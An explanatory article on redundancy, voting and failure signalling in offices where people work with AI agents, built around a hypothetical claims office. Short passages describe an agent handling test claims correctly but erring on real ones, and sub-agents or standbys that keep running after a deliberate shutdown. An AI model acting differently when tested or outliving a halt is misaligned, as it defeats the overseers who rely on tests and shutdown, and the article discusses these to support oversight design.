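# Redundancy and failure signalling in systems of people and AI

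## What it means for a system of people and AI to stay stable

Redundancy and failure signalling are the two basic ways to keep a system working while some of its parts are broken. Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job, so that the job still gets done if one of them fails. A failure signal is any message or observable change that indicates to another part of the system that something has failed. Engineers rely on both in airliners, power plants and computer networks. The modern idea of redundancy goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Downer (2009) recounts in *When Failure is an Option* that von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and taking the majority's answer as true, which could make the whole more reliable than any of its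 parts.

The same problem now arises in offices where people work alongside AI agents. An AI agent here means a program built around a large language model (an AI system that produces text in response to text). It plans a step, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and repeats. In a large enough office, some agent or person is always failing.

### A claims office

A hypothetical office settles 10,000 insurance claims a day. Ten AI agents, all running on the same model, handle 1,000 claims each. They extract from the documents who holds the policy, what happened and what the repair cost. Another AI agent compares these facts with the policy and pays the claim, refuses it or flags it for a person. It flags 500 claims a day, so each of the ten reviewers gets 50 and has a little under ten minutes per claim.

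The office and its figures are invented, but real insurers have similar arrangements. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (March 2026) reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, with uncertain cases going to human experts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025) describes seven agents that handle spoiled-food claims in Australia, checking coverage, weather and signs of fraud, among other things, before a person decides on the payout. These are the company's own accounts, and neither gives an error rate.

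A *node* is one person, AI system or conventional machine that does part of the work and depends on others. Every agent and reviewer in the office is a node, and so is the database of policies. The office is *stable* if it keeps delivering acceptable service, or returns to it, when some nodes fail. Someone has to define "acceptable". Suppose the managers want every claim settled within two days and no more than 50 in 10,000 settled wrongly. The office can then remain stable when one agent fails, but 300 wrong payments a day make it unstable even if every machine is running.

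Computer engineers use a similar test. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a system dependable if it avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". It also divides what people usually call a failure into a fault, an error and a failure. A fault is the cause, such as a model's weakness with a certain invoice layout. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces inside the system, such as a wrong amount in a record. A failure occurs when the system delivers wrong service to whoever depends on it. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, a misspelt street name does no harm if no rule uses it. But when one node passes wrong output to another, the first node's failure becomes a fault for the second, and the sequence starts again.

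A failure becomes a *cascade* when it spreads to other nodes because they rely on the failed node or take over its load. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example of the first route in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. By the time a manager notices, the company has committed millions, although the three later agents did their jobs correctly on the figures they received. A failure can also spread through load. If one of the ten extraction agents stops, the other nine must handle 1,111 claims each, and if that is too much for one of them, the remaining eight must handle 1,250 each.

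### Four ways for a node to fail

A node that fails by stopping is relatively easy to handle. Each node can send a *heartbeat*, a short message at fixed intervals, and the rest of the system treats a node as dead when several heartbeats in a row fail to arrive. An exact copy can serve as the backup, unless whatever stopped the original also stops the copy. This happened on the European rocket Ariane 5 in June 1996. According to Downer, the guidance software generated a number too big for the system to handle, so the computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which reached the same number and shut down a few milliseconds later.

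A node that slows down still sends heartbeats, so the slowdown has to be detected from a missed deadline or the age of the oldest claim in the queue. Spare capacity helps, but a fresh copy that replaces the slow node and inherits the same queue may be no faster. With human reviewers, overload may not slow the queue at all. If flagged claims double to 1,000 a day, each reviewer has under five minutes per claim, and the queue may keep moving because the reviewers have stopped reading closely, which an alarm on queue length would not detect. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, attribute this lapse in attention to automation bias (over-trust in a machine's output) and fatigue from repeated approvals, and warn that it can go on long before any particular mistake gets through.

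Output that is wrong but looks right is harder to catch than a breakdown. Suppose a chain of garages redesigns its invoices to show the price before discount in bold above the sum due, and the extraction agents copy the bold figure. The office then pays about £80 too much on each of 300 claims a day. Every heartbeat still arrives, every claim is on time, and every field holds a plausible number, so a spare agent that waits for a breakdown never starts. A second copy of the same agent would probably copy the same bold figure. A useful backup is a node that reads the invoice by a different method, or that works from the garage's price list without reading the invoice. A gap between the two amounts then signals the failure.

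Lastly, a node can behave differently towards different observers, which is called a Byzantine failure. The deciding agent might write "refused" in its letter to the claimant but send "pay" to the payment program, or handle every test claim correctly but make mistakes on real ones. Avižienis and colleagues point out that some observers may still receive correct service, so observers have to compare what they received to detect the failure reliably. The system also needs more backup nodes than it would for a plain crash, because the sound nodes must reach agreement while the faulty one sends each of them something different.

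Any of these is a *silent failure* if it produces no failure signal, and wrong output that looks right very often is. (Avižienis and colleagues use the phrase for a node that sends nothing at all; their term for a failure without a warning is "unsignaled failure".)

Designers can also prepare for the wrong type of failure. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth pitched upwards on its own because of a faulty accelerometer, which measures changes in motion. The accelerometer had a backup, but Downer writes that the designers had assumed a broken one would put out zero volts, and this one put out a high voltage, which the computer did not handle correctly.

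### Backups

*Replicas* are several nodes given the same job at the same time. The ten extraction agents are not replicas, since each reads different claims. They can take over a failed agent's work, but each claim is still read by only one agent. To have replicas, the office would send each claim to three agents and add a *voter*, the rule, program or person that combines the three answers into one. Working out how much this improves reliability takes mathematics, but two problems are clear without it. First, if one replica goes wrong and loses every vote, the payments stay correct and nobody notices that the office no longer has a spare. Avižienis and colleagues therefore recommend detecting errors even where the vote corrects them. Second, the voter can fail too. Adding a second voter doesn't solve this, because something must then choose between the two. In the words of a 1993 report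 that Downer quotes, such mechanisms "just have to work correctly".

A *standby* is a spare node that works only after another has failed. It costs less to run than a replica, but it needs a signal to start it, and it can deteriorate without anyone noticing. Downer's example is the rudder control of the Boeing 737, which had a second slide that the system rarely used. The US aviation regulator objected in 1995 that this slide could fail without anyone knowing, leaving the aircraft for long periods one further failure away from disaster. The office's equivalent would be an old claims program, stored as a spare, that still contains last year's policy terms.

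Neither helps against a *common-cause failure*, in which several nodes fail together because of something they share. Reid and colleagues, in the 2025 report, imagine five fraud-detection agents tuned from one base model. Fraudsters find wording that the model misclassifies, all five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Human auditors eventually spot the pattern. The remedy is *diverse redundancy*, which uses nodes built or trained differently so that they fail on different cases. Diversity comes in degrees. Models from two companies may have learned from much the same text. Aircraft designers go further when they measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so that even the inputs differ, although a violent enough storm may still disturb more than one of them.

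People can cover one another's work, and sometimes a machine's. But an insurer's ten reviewers cannot take over all the work of its deciding agent, which settles 9,500 claims a day without them. At 50 claims per person per day, the office would need another 190 reviewers. In an emergency, the ten can pick out the urgent claims and let the rest wait. Avižienis and colleagues call this a degraded mode, and it may well be acceptable for two days. People can also be a common cause of failure. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same staff serviced all three engines and left the same oil seals off each. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same job on different engines.

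### Signals

A missed heartbeat shows within seconds that a node has stopped, but nothing more. A *self-report* can give more detail, as when the deciding agent marks a claim as uncertain or a reviewer admits to rushing the last twenty items, but it covers only what the node can detect about its own work. A *report by a peer* requires a peer that can see the problem, and small design details determine whether it can. In a 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight. If the request is free text, the booking agent fills the gaps with the usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to use a form with fixed fields, the booking agent sees that the departure airport is blank and stops to ask.

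*Disagreement between replicas* can expose wrong output that no single node would report, as long as the replicas do not all make the same mistake. Comparing outputs with what later happened can also expose errors, but it takes longer. Allianz, for example, has dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes. *Complaints from outside* come last, and they are lopsided because a claimant who was underpaid by £80 may ring up, while one who was overpaid by £80 has little reason to.

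Each kind of signal can produce a *false alarm*, a failure signal given when nothing has failed, so adding more kinds does not always help. If a second reader wrongly objects to one sound claim in a hundred, the reviewers get about 100 extra claims a day, and the time they have for each claim drops from nearly ten minutes to eight.

The office can test whether this works by *fault injection*, which means breaking a node on purpose to see how the rest respond. For example, it can stop an extraction agent at noon and watch the queue. It can also add claims with known mistakes to the reviewers' pile and count how many they catch, a test that Reid and colleagues recommend for human oversight generally.

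### Authority, liability and shutdown

Stability is often confused with three other questions: who may decide (authority), who pays for harm (liability) and how to stop a node (shutdown). Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a shutdown, which is an intentional halt ordered by someone authorised to do so, from an outage, which results from a failure.

Suppose the claims office has settled all three. The deciding agent may pay up to £2,000 on its own. A contract divides any losses between the insurer and the software vendor. A red button stops the agent within a second, and the managers test it monthly. Then the garages change their invoices. The overpayments all fall under £2,000, so the agent stays within its authority. Nobody knows of a loss, so nobody invokes the contract or presses the button. After twenty working days the office has settled 6,000 claims wrongly, at a cost of £480,000.

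Giving a person the final say does not close this gap by itself. In the Australian scheme, a claims professional makes every payout decision, and Allianz says that person receives a summary written by an audit agent. If the weather agent had matched a claim to the wrong storm, the summary could repeat the mistake, and the claims professional would see a recommendation with no sign of it.

Now suppose an office has settled nothing. The managers disagree about whether the agent may refuse claims, the insurer and the vendor are in court, and nobody has written down how to switch the agent off. But a model from another developer also reads every invoice, and a clerk checks thirty payments each afternoon against the garages' accounts. This office has a good chance of learning about the bold figure on the first day.

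Somebody would still need to act on a failure signal, and their willingness to do so depends partly on redundancy. Stopping a node causes little disruption only if something else can do its work. The person who can stop it knows that ten reviewers cannot handle 9,500 claims, and will hesitate. Backups can also undo a deliberate stop. A standby that starts after missed heartbeats will also start when a manager halts the first agent, unless the halt sends its own signal. Reid and colleagues describe a related problem, in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running with nobody in charge of them.

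Liability affects both failure signals and backups. Fear of blame suppresses reports. It can also matter who chooses between redundant parts. Downer argues that when an aircraft maker leaves this choice to the pilot, the maker's proof of reliability leaves out the weak point, and courts and newspapers rarely hold the maker accountable for pilot error. An office that names a reviewer as the last safeguard but allows only five minutes per claim may have shifted the blame without adding much of a check.

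### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on what keeps such an office stable, and each has different limits. Mathematical theory shows exactly what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they hold. Downer objects to reliability figures in aviation, for example, because they assume an independence between parts that nobody can measure. Controlled experiments can show cause, since the experimenter plants the fault and knows the right answer, though planted faults and short tasks may not resemble a year of real claims. Records of AI agents in use come from real work, but they contain only the failures that left a trace. Case studies of outages show the order in which things broke and what the backups actually did. They cannot give a failure rate, because investigators seldom write up the occasions when a backup worked unnoticed. Surveys and reporting schemes can reach failures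 that no machine logged, but only those that people are willing to report. The public record is especially thin for AI agents. Reid and colleagues observe that the general incident databases pick up harms only once they are public, and that companies keep the subtler failures they find to themselves out of concern for their reputation.

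## Theory: how much reliability backups add

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures, published in 1956), worked out how accurate a machine can be when every part sometimes gives the wrong output. Without correction, errors build up until a memory cell with a small chance of error in each cycle is right only half the time, so its content is worthless. He took a majority vote of three copies of the machine, but the "majority organ" that takes the vote is as unreliable as every other part.

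If one copy is wrong with probability η and the majority organ malfunctions with probability ε, the combined output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). If the machine repeats this at every step of a long computation and ε is below one in six, the error settles a little above ε. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time give a machine that is wrong about 10% of the time. If ε is one in six or more, the chance of error approaches one half. Unlike this rough argument, the strict proof also had to cover parts whose three inputs do not normally agree, where voting gives no protection, and it required ε below 0.73%. The method was also impractical because the number of parts triples with each step. A calculation 160 steps deep would multiply them by about 2 × 10⁷⁶, more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

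A design that needs fewer parts replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. Anything in between is a malfunction. With parts that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions on about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 on fewer than one in a billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that had to run for eight hours between errors would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of his day, but he had shown that reliable machines can be built from unreliable parts.

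The proof assumes that errors are independent, which requires constantly shuffling the bundles, because otherwise a mistake can return to the part that made it and persist. The proof also assumes that each part has the same chance of error at all times and on all inputs, which von Neumann called "an unrealistic assumption". It doesn't hold for an AI agent that reads invoices, since a typed page is easier to read than a photograph of a handwritten one.

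### Two out of three

Suppose the claims office sends every claim to three extraction agents, each of which is wrong on p = 10% of claims, and uses whatever answer at least two of them give. A given pair errs while the third agent is right with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three possible pairs, so exactly two agents err on 3p²(1 − p) = 2.7% of claims. All three err on p³ = 0.1%. At least two agents therefore err on 3p² − 2p³ = 2.8% of claims.

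The office has cut its wrong readings from 1,000 a day to 280, at three times the cost, but its managers allow only 50. If the errors are independent, five replicas would reduce the number to about 86 and seven to about 27.

The formula is slightly pessimistic, because it counts every case of two wrong agents as a failure. If two agents misread an invoice differently, there is no majority, and the voter can flag the claim. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about three language models that read hazard codes from web pages on chemicals. If one model omits one code and another omits a different one, each code still gets two votes.

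The result also depends on the three agents being equally good. If they err on 1%, 10% and 40% of claims, then by the same reasoning the majority vote errs on 4.4%. This is far below the worst agent's error rate but more than four times the best agent's, because the two weaker agents sometimes outvote the best one. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore advise designers to compare a voting system with its best single member, which fits their results from testing the three models.

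### Causes that the replicas share

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that replicas fail independently. Even agents built on different models may work from the same instructions. Tunctürk and colleagues account for this with the beta-factor model, which they take from an international standard on the safety of electronic systems. It divides each replica's failures into those that affect all replicas at once and those that occur independently.

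Suppose 20% of each extractor's failures come from a shared cause. On 0.2 × 10% = 2% of claims, all three fail together and the vote is useless. On the other 98%, each extractor fails with probability (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 8.2%, and the two-out-of-three formula turns this into 1.9%. The total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.019, or about 3.9%. (If the replicas differ in quality, the model takes the shared part as a fraction of the best one's failures, since a cause that defeats all three cannot strike more often than the best one fails.)

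The increase from 2.8% to 3.9% matters more than its size suggests, because extra replicas can remove only the independent failures. With a shared cause on 2% of claims, the office will never get below 200 wrong readings a day, however many replicas it adds. Shared failures also matter more when the replicas are better. If each extractor errs on only 1% of claims, independent voting cuts the errors to about 0.03%, a 34-fold improvement. With 20% of failures shared, voting cuts them only to 0.22%, less than a fivefold improvement.

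### The voter and the input

The voter can fail as well. Tunctürk and colleagues put the whole system's failure probability at v + (1 − v)F, where v is the voter's own failure probability and F is the probability that replica failures make the vote wrong. If the voter fails on 5% of claims and F is 3.9%, the system fails on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.039, or about 8.7%, of claims, compared with 10% for a single extractor.

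The table gives the percentage of claims that come out wrong when each extractor alone is wrong on 10%.

| Share of each extractor's failures that have a common cause | Voter never fails | Voter fails on 5% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 8.1% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 14.5% |

Adding replicas cannot bring the total error rate below v, because every answer passes through the voter, which can mishandle a claim that every replica read correctly. With unlimited replicas, a 20% shared cause and this voter, the office would still get 6.9% of claims wrong. Von Neumann observed the same limit in machines with a single output wire, which cannot be more reliable than the last part before that wire. His bundles avoid the limit only because they carry the answer on many wires. The office cannot spread its answer this way, because a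 payment is a single act.

How often a voter fails depends on its task. A few lines of conventional code that compare three numbers will almost never fail. But if the replicas write free text, the voter has to decide whether "£1,200 less excess" and "£950" are the same answer, and a language model doing this could plausibly fail on 5% of claims.

A more capable voter could, in principle, do better than counting, because counting always picks the wrong answer when most replicas are wrong, even if one replica has the right one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a voter that finds the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and compares the evidence on each side. It beat majority voting by about three percentage points on average across four sets of mathematics and general questions. An ordinary language-model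 judge did slightly worse than counting in three of the four multi-agent systems they tried. Replacing a count with judgement can therefore raise or lower the voter's failure rate.

A person can review the disputed claims, as Tunctürk and colleagues suggest, but the calculation must then include that person's own probability of failure. The workload is also a problem. If three independent extractors each have a 10% error rate, one will disagree with the other two on 24.3% of claims. That is 2,430 claims a day, and the office's ten reviewers can handle 500.

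Voting also cannot correct errors that arise before the replicas receive their input. Suppose the program that scans the invoices cuts off the bottom line on 3% of them. All three extractors read the same damaged image and may well agree, in which case the vote passes the result. Even perfect extractors and a perfect voter could not recover the right figure for those claims. The office would have to duplicate the scanning as well, or get the figure from somewhere else. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the example of a missile defence system, which should have several radars as well as several computers.

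None of these calculations includes the new faults that the added parts may introduce, and these faults are part of the dispute over whether backups make complex systems safer.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, applied the majority formula to juries. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. Under his theorem, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 15 voters is right 79% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 15 is right 21% of the time, so adding replicas to a task that they usually get wrong makes the majority less likely to be right.

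Both conclusions are contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes rival theorems in which some limited group size is best, or in which even enormous groups remain fallible. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* explains one way the theorem's independence assumption fails. The assumption requires that the jurors' votes have no common cause more recent than the fact they are voting on, such as whether the defendant is guilty. But jurors all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors who read it competently produces a larger majority for the wrong verdict. The extractors reading the damaged invoice are in the same position.

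Correlation gives a rough measure of how much a group loses this way. If N voters have errors with the same variance s² and a correlation of r between any two of them, the variance of their average is (s²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r). The average of M independent voters would have a variance of s²/M. Setting the two equal gives M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r), the effective number of voters. Fifteen voters with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 15/8, or about 1.9. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no group, however large, counts as more than two independent voters.

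Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, use this formula for teams of language models. The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies from claim to claim. It does not give the probability that the majority is right, which can differ widely between groups with the same effective number.

Suppose two offices each have 15 replicas, and in both offices each replica is right on 90% of claims, the correlation between replicas is 0.5, and the effective number of replicas is 1.9. In the first office, the replicas all give the same answer on half the claims, and that answer is right 90% of the time. They err independently on the other half. The majority is wrong on 5% of all claims. In the second office, every replica is right on the same 82% of claims, but on the remaining 18% each is independently wrong 55% of the time.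 The majority is wrong on about 12% of all claims, compared with 10% for a single replica.

The second office also shows that replicas can be correlated without influencing one another, because some claims are harder than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that when the voters are repeated runs of one model, adding runs makes the vote converge on the answer that model gives most often to each question. If that answer is wrong, more runs make the error more certain. For right-or-wrong answers, they also show that voting with unlimited runs can change accuracy by at most 2a(1 − a)(1 − r), where a is the accuracy of a single run and r is the correlation between runs. With 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, that is nine percentage points, up or down.

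The effective number is more directly useful when the office averages estimates, such as several agents' guesses at the cost of a new roof. The squared error then has a random part, which is inversely proportional to the effective number, and a part due to shared bias, which does not shrink. If each agent's guess is £500 too high on average, averaging a thousand guesses will not remove that £500 error.

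### How many replicas it takes to survive f faulty ones

Computer scientists also ask how many nodes a system needs to keep working whenever up to f of them are faulty, whatever the faulty nodes do. This question involves no probabilities, and its answer depends on how the nodes fail.

If faulty nodes visibly stop, f + 1 nodes are enough to tolerate f failures. In *Byzantine Generals in Action*, Schneider defines a "fail-stop" processor as one that halts before it can expose a wrong result, halts in a way other processors can detect, and keeps its protected storage intact. Any answer that arrives is therefore correct, and a single surviving node can provide it.

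The word "visibly" matters because, if the connection between two halves of a system breaks, each half may treat the other as stopped and carry on, and the office may pay a claim twice. Common replication methods prevent this by requiring a majority of all nodes to agree, since any two majorities share at least one node. Two such methods, Paxos and Raft, therefore need 2f + 1 nodes to survive f stops, according to lecture slides by Canini.

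If faulty nodes can return wrong answers and a trusted voter collects the answers, the system needs 2f + 1 nodes to tolerate f faulty ones. In the worst case, all f faulty nodes return the same wrong answer, and it takes f + 1 sound nodes to outvote them. This count assumes that sound nodes all give the same answer, which, as Lamport and colleagues point out, requires them to work from the same input. If three extractors look up a policy while someone is updating it, they may disagree even though none is faulty.

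If there is no trusted voter and the nodes have to agree among themselves by ordinary unsigned messages, the system needs 3f + 1 nodes. This is because of the Byzantine failures described earlier, in which a faulty node sends different things to different nodes.

In a system of three agents, a coordinator orders two payment agents, A and B, either both to pay or both to refuse. If A and B are both sound, they must do the same thing. If the coordinator is sound, any sound payment agent must follow its order. Because the coordinator or the other payment agent might be faulty, A and B tell each other what order they received.

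Suppose A receives "pay" from the coordinator, while B reports that it received "refuse". Either the coordinator is sound and B is faulty, in which case A must pay, or the coordinator is faulty and sent different orders. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to pay in both. By the same reasoning, B has to refuse whenever the coordinator sends it "refuse". A faulty coordinator can therefore make two sound agents do opposite things, and no procedure for three agents can prevent it.

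To extend this to larger groups, Lamport and colleagues suppose that 3f nodes could cope with f faulty ones. Three nodes could then each simulate a third of the group. If one of the three were faulty, at most f of the simulated nodes would be faulty, so three nodes could cope with one faulty node. That is impossible, so coping with f faulty nodes takes more than 3f nodes in total. Rough agreement, such as getting sound nodes to act within ten minutes of one another, takes just as many.

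Four agents can tolerate one faulty member. One agent, the coordinator, sends an order to the other three. Each of them passes on what it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three values it has. If one of the three is faulty, the other two still have two correct copies of the order each. If the coordinator is faulty, the other three end up with the same three values, so they reach the same decision. This takes nine messages. Tolerating two faulty members with the same method takes seven agents and 156 messages.

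The same minimum number of nodes applies when messages can arrive arbitrarily late, but for a different reason. A node can wait for only n − f of the n answers, because f nodes might never reply. The missing nodes may be working correctly but slow, so f of the answers it does have may be false. The remaining n − 2f answers must outnumber the f false ones, so n must again be at least 3f + 1. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* describes a replication method with this same minimum for networks such as the internet.

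Three agents are enough to handle one fault if they sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge. A and B can show each other the signed orders, see that the coordinator signed both "pay" and "refuse", and fall back on a rule they agreed in advance. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but it doesn't prove that the order is right.

To survive two faulty nodes, a system needs three nodes if faulty nodes stop visibly, five if a trusted voter collects answers that may be wrong, and seven if the nodes must agree without signatures. These guarantees hold only while no more than two nodes are faulty. A shared cause can make more than two fail at once, for instance if all seven agents run on one model.

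### Spare capacity

When nodes share the work instead of duplicating it, the remaining nodes need enough spare capacity to take over a failed node's share. Ten nodes at 95% load are doing 9.5 nodes' worth of work. If one stops, the other nine would each have to run at 105.6%, which they cannot do. In general, N nodes can absorb the loss of k of them only if their load is no higher than (N − k)/N. Ten nodes must stay at or below 90% to lose one and at or below 80% to lose two, and these limits leave no room for a rise in demand.

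The effect of exceeding the limit depends on how the nodes handle overload. In the claims office, ten agents that handle 1,000 claims each at 95% load could manage about 1,053 each at full capacity. If one failed, the other nine could settle 9,474 of the day's 10,000 claims, and the backlog would grow by about 526 a day. If the unsettled claims queue, it would take about five weeks before new ones had to wait two days, the longest the managers allow, so the office has plenty of time to replace the agent. Ten agents would then clear the backlog at 526 a day, so each day of the outage takes another day to work off. But if overloaded agents crash, the failure cascades, because each crash raises the load on the rest, to 119% of capacity with eight agents left and 136% with seven. Queueing also doesn't help a system whose answers are needed within seconds.

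If nodes fail one at a time, a larger pool needs a smaller share of spare capacity. Two nodes have to run at 50% or less to cover for each other, but a hundred nodes can run at 99% and still lose one. But if fifty of the hundred depend on one company's model and fifty on another's, an outage at either company removes half the capacity at once, and the safe load is back to 50%. If all hundred depend on the same model, no node is left to take over when it fails.

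Voting systems can also run short of capacity. An office that reads each of its 10,000 daily claims three times needs capacity for 30,000 readings a day. If it loses a third of that capacity, it can still read every claim twice, but two readings that disagree leave no majority. When Tunctürk and colleagues lost a reply from one of their three models, their voter required the other two to agree, so an omission by either one was enough to lose a hazard code. If two independent extractors each err on 10% of claims, exactly one of them will be wrong on 18%. That would leave 1,800 claims a day in dispute, more than three times what the reviewers can handle. A single extractor would settle all 10,000 claims but get 1,000 wrong, with no disagreement to show which ones.

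## Theory: how a failure becomes known and what happens next

A spare node is no use to the office until something reveals that another node has failed. The simplest signal is a missed heartbeat, which depends on a *timeout*, the time a program waits before it treats a silent node as dead. During that wait, a dead node can't be distinguished from a slow one, because neither sends anything.

### Dead or slow

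Suppose the extraction agents finish most claims in 20 seconds, but 1% of claims take more than a minute and 0.1% take more than five minutes. If the office treats an agent as crashed after one minute without an answer, it will be wrong about 100 times a day. If it waits five minutes, it will be wrong about ten times a day, but every real crash will go unnoticed for five minutes.

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, worked out how good a failure signal has to be. Their *failure detector* is a program at each node that lists the other nodes it suspects have crashed. It can make mistakes and correct them later, and two nodes' lists may differ. *Completeness* means that every crashed node is eventually listed. *Accuracy* limits how often working nodes are listed. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a detector that lists every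 node is complete and one that lists none is accurate.

A group can reach a joint decision even if its members' lists of crashed nodes are not very accurate. It is enough that a majority of the nodes keep working, that every crashed node eventually stays on at least one working node's list, and that, from some point on, at least one working node stays off every other working node's list. The other working nodes may be wrongly listed and then removed again, over and over, forever.

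Chandra and Toueg also describe an adaptive timeout. When a node's heartbeat is late, the detector adds the node to its list of suspected failures. If the heartbeat then arrives, the detector removes the node and lengthens its timeout. In many real systems this eventually stops the false alarms about at least one node, but this isn't guaranteed if delays have no upper limit.

With a suitable agreement procedure, a bad detector may delay the payment agents' decision on a claim, or even prevent it, but it will not lead them to decide differently from one another. An office that starts a standby after each timeout without such a procedure may pay a claim twice. Isis, an older system, made false suspicions true by forcing the suspected nodes to shut down.

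Without clocks or timeouts, no fixed set of rules can guarantee that nodes will reach agreement on yes or no if one of them may stop without warning. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved this in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* for systems where messages can take arbitrarily long. The result holds even if every message eventually arrives intact and no node sends a false one.

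The proof shows that an unlucky order of messages can keep the group undecided forever. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have reached a point where their decision depends on which of two messages A handles first. One order leads to "pay" and the other to "refuse". A might fail at that point, so B and C must be able to finish without it. But they cannot see which message A handled first, so they would make the same decision in both cases, and it would be wrong in one of them. A single step therefore cannot settle the decision in this way. From some starting positions, the group can take an endless series of steps that each leave both outcomes open.

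Fischer and colleagues concluded that designers must assume something about timing or accept a weaker guarantee, such as a decision reached with probability 1, not that agreement is impossible in practice. They also showed that the difficulty comes from nodes dying midway. If a majority are alive at the start and none dies later, the group can always decide, even though no node knows in advance which others are dead.

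### Healthy to the monitor, broken to its users

Both results concern nodes that stop. In a *gray failure*, a node keeps running and looks healthy to its monitor while its users find it broken. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes several from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In one type of incident, a software bug cut customers' virtual machines off from the network. The monitor still received their heartbeats through a working route inside the host computer, so nothing happened until a customer complained.

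The paper attributes most cloud incidents to gray failure. It bases this on the first-hand experience of engineers at one company and gives no count, but Li and Huang (2024), in a later talk also titled *Gray Failure*, still attributed the major breakdowns in cloud services to it. A separate collection, *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018), contains 101 reports of hardware that kept running far below its normal speed, such as processors that ran at half speed for lack of power.

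An extraction agent would be in gray failure if it answered every heartbeat but returned a blank form for every handwritten invoice. The £80 overpayments described earlier do not fit the definition, because it requires at least one user to observe a problem. Huang and colleagues do not count a case as a failure if neither the user nor the monitor notices it. That may suit a cloud provider, whose customers notice slow service, but not an insurer.

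Gray failure can also make extra redundancy harmful. In Azure's network, many switches offer alternative routes. If a switch crashes, traffic goes around it, but if it randomly loses some messages, traffic keeps going through it. Suppose a request sends m messages, each through one of n switches at random. The chance that the request uses a particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. With 20 switches and 100 messages, this is 99.4%, so one bad switch can delay almost every request. If each switch is in gray failure 1% of the time, at least one is bad 3.9% of the time with four switches and 18% of the time with twenty.

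To detect such failures, the office could send a test invoice with a known answer through the same route as real claims every ten minutes. It could also compare speed, blank fields and refusals, as well as heartbeats. Huang and colleagues recommend imitating users in this way, but warn that too many test requests can burden a system that is already struggling. They also recommend pooling reports from many nodes. When virtual machines crashed because they could not reach their disks, the computing, storage and networking teams blamed one another until engineers mapped the crashes onto the network and found which switches and storage units they had in common. Panorama, a system Ryan Huang presents as an answer to gray failure, turns ordinary components into observers of the components they use.

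### Spares that die unnoticed

A voter hides failures by design. Suppose three extraction agents read every claim. Each has the same chance of breaking permanently every day and lasts 1,000 days on average, and a broken agent gives only wrong answers. The first agent breaks after 333 days on average, and the other two outvote it. One of those two breaks after another 500 days on average, and then the vote fails. The trio lasts 833 days on average, less than the 1,000 days for a single agent.

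The trio is still better for a short job. After 100 days, the probability that the vote has failed is 2.5%, compared with 9.5% for one agent. To keep this advantage, the office has to know which agents are broken and replace them. If the voter reports broken agents and the office replaces each within a day, the vote fails only when a second agent breaks during that day. The chance of this is about one in 500, so the average time to failure rises to about 500 × 333 days, or 456 years. A failure with a shared cause would happen long before then. Huang and colleagues make the same objection to masking gray failures, since the number of broken parts left unreplaced can grow until it exceeds what the system can tolerate.

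The voter can detect a failing agent just by counting how often each agent is outvoted. If each agent independently errs on 10% of claims, each is the only one in error on about 810 claims a day. If one agent's error rate rises to 15%, its count rises to about 1,215, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 27.

With two replicas, a disagreement reveals a fault but not which replica has it. In a 1987 report, the US standards agency now called NIST similarly noted that comparing repeated runs of a program can expose errors, but only many runs can show which results are right. A pair can still be useful if it stops whenever its members disagree, because it then behaves much like the fail-stop processor described earlier, and a second pair can take over. This doesn't work when both members make the same mistake.

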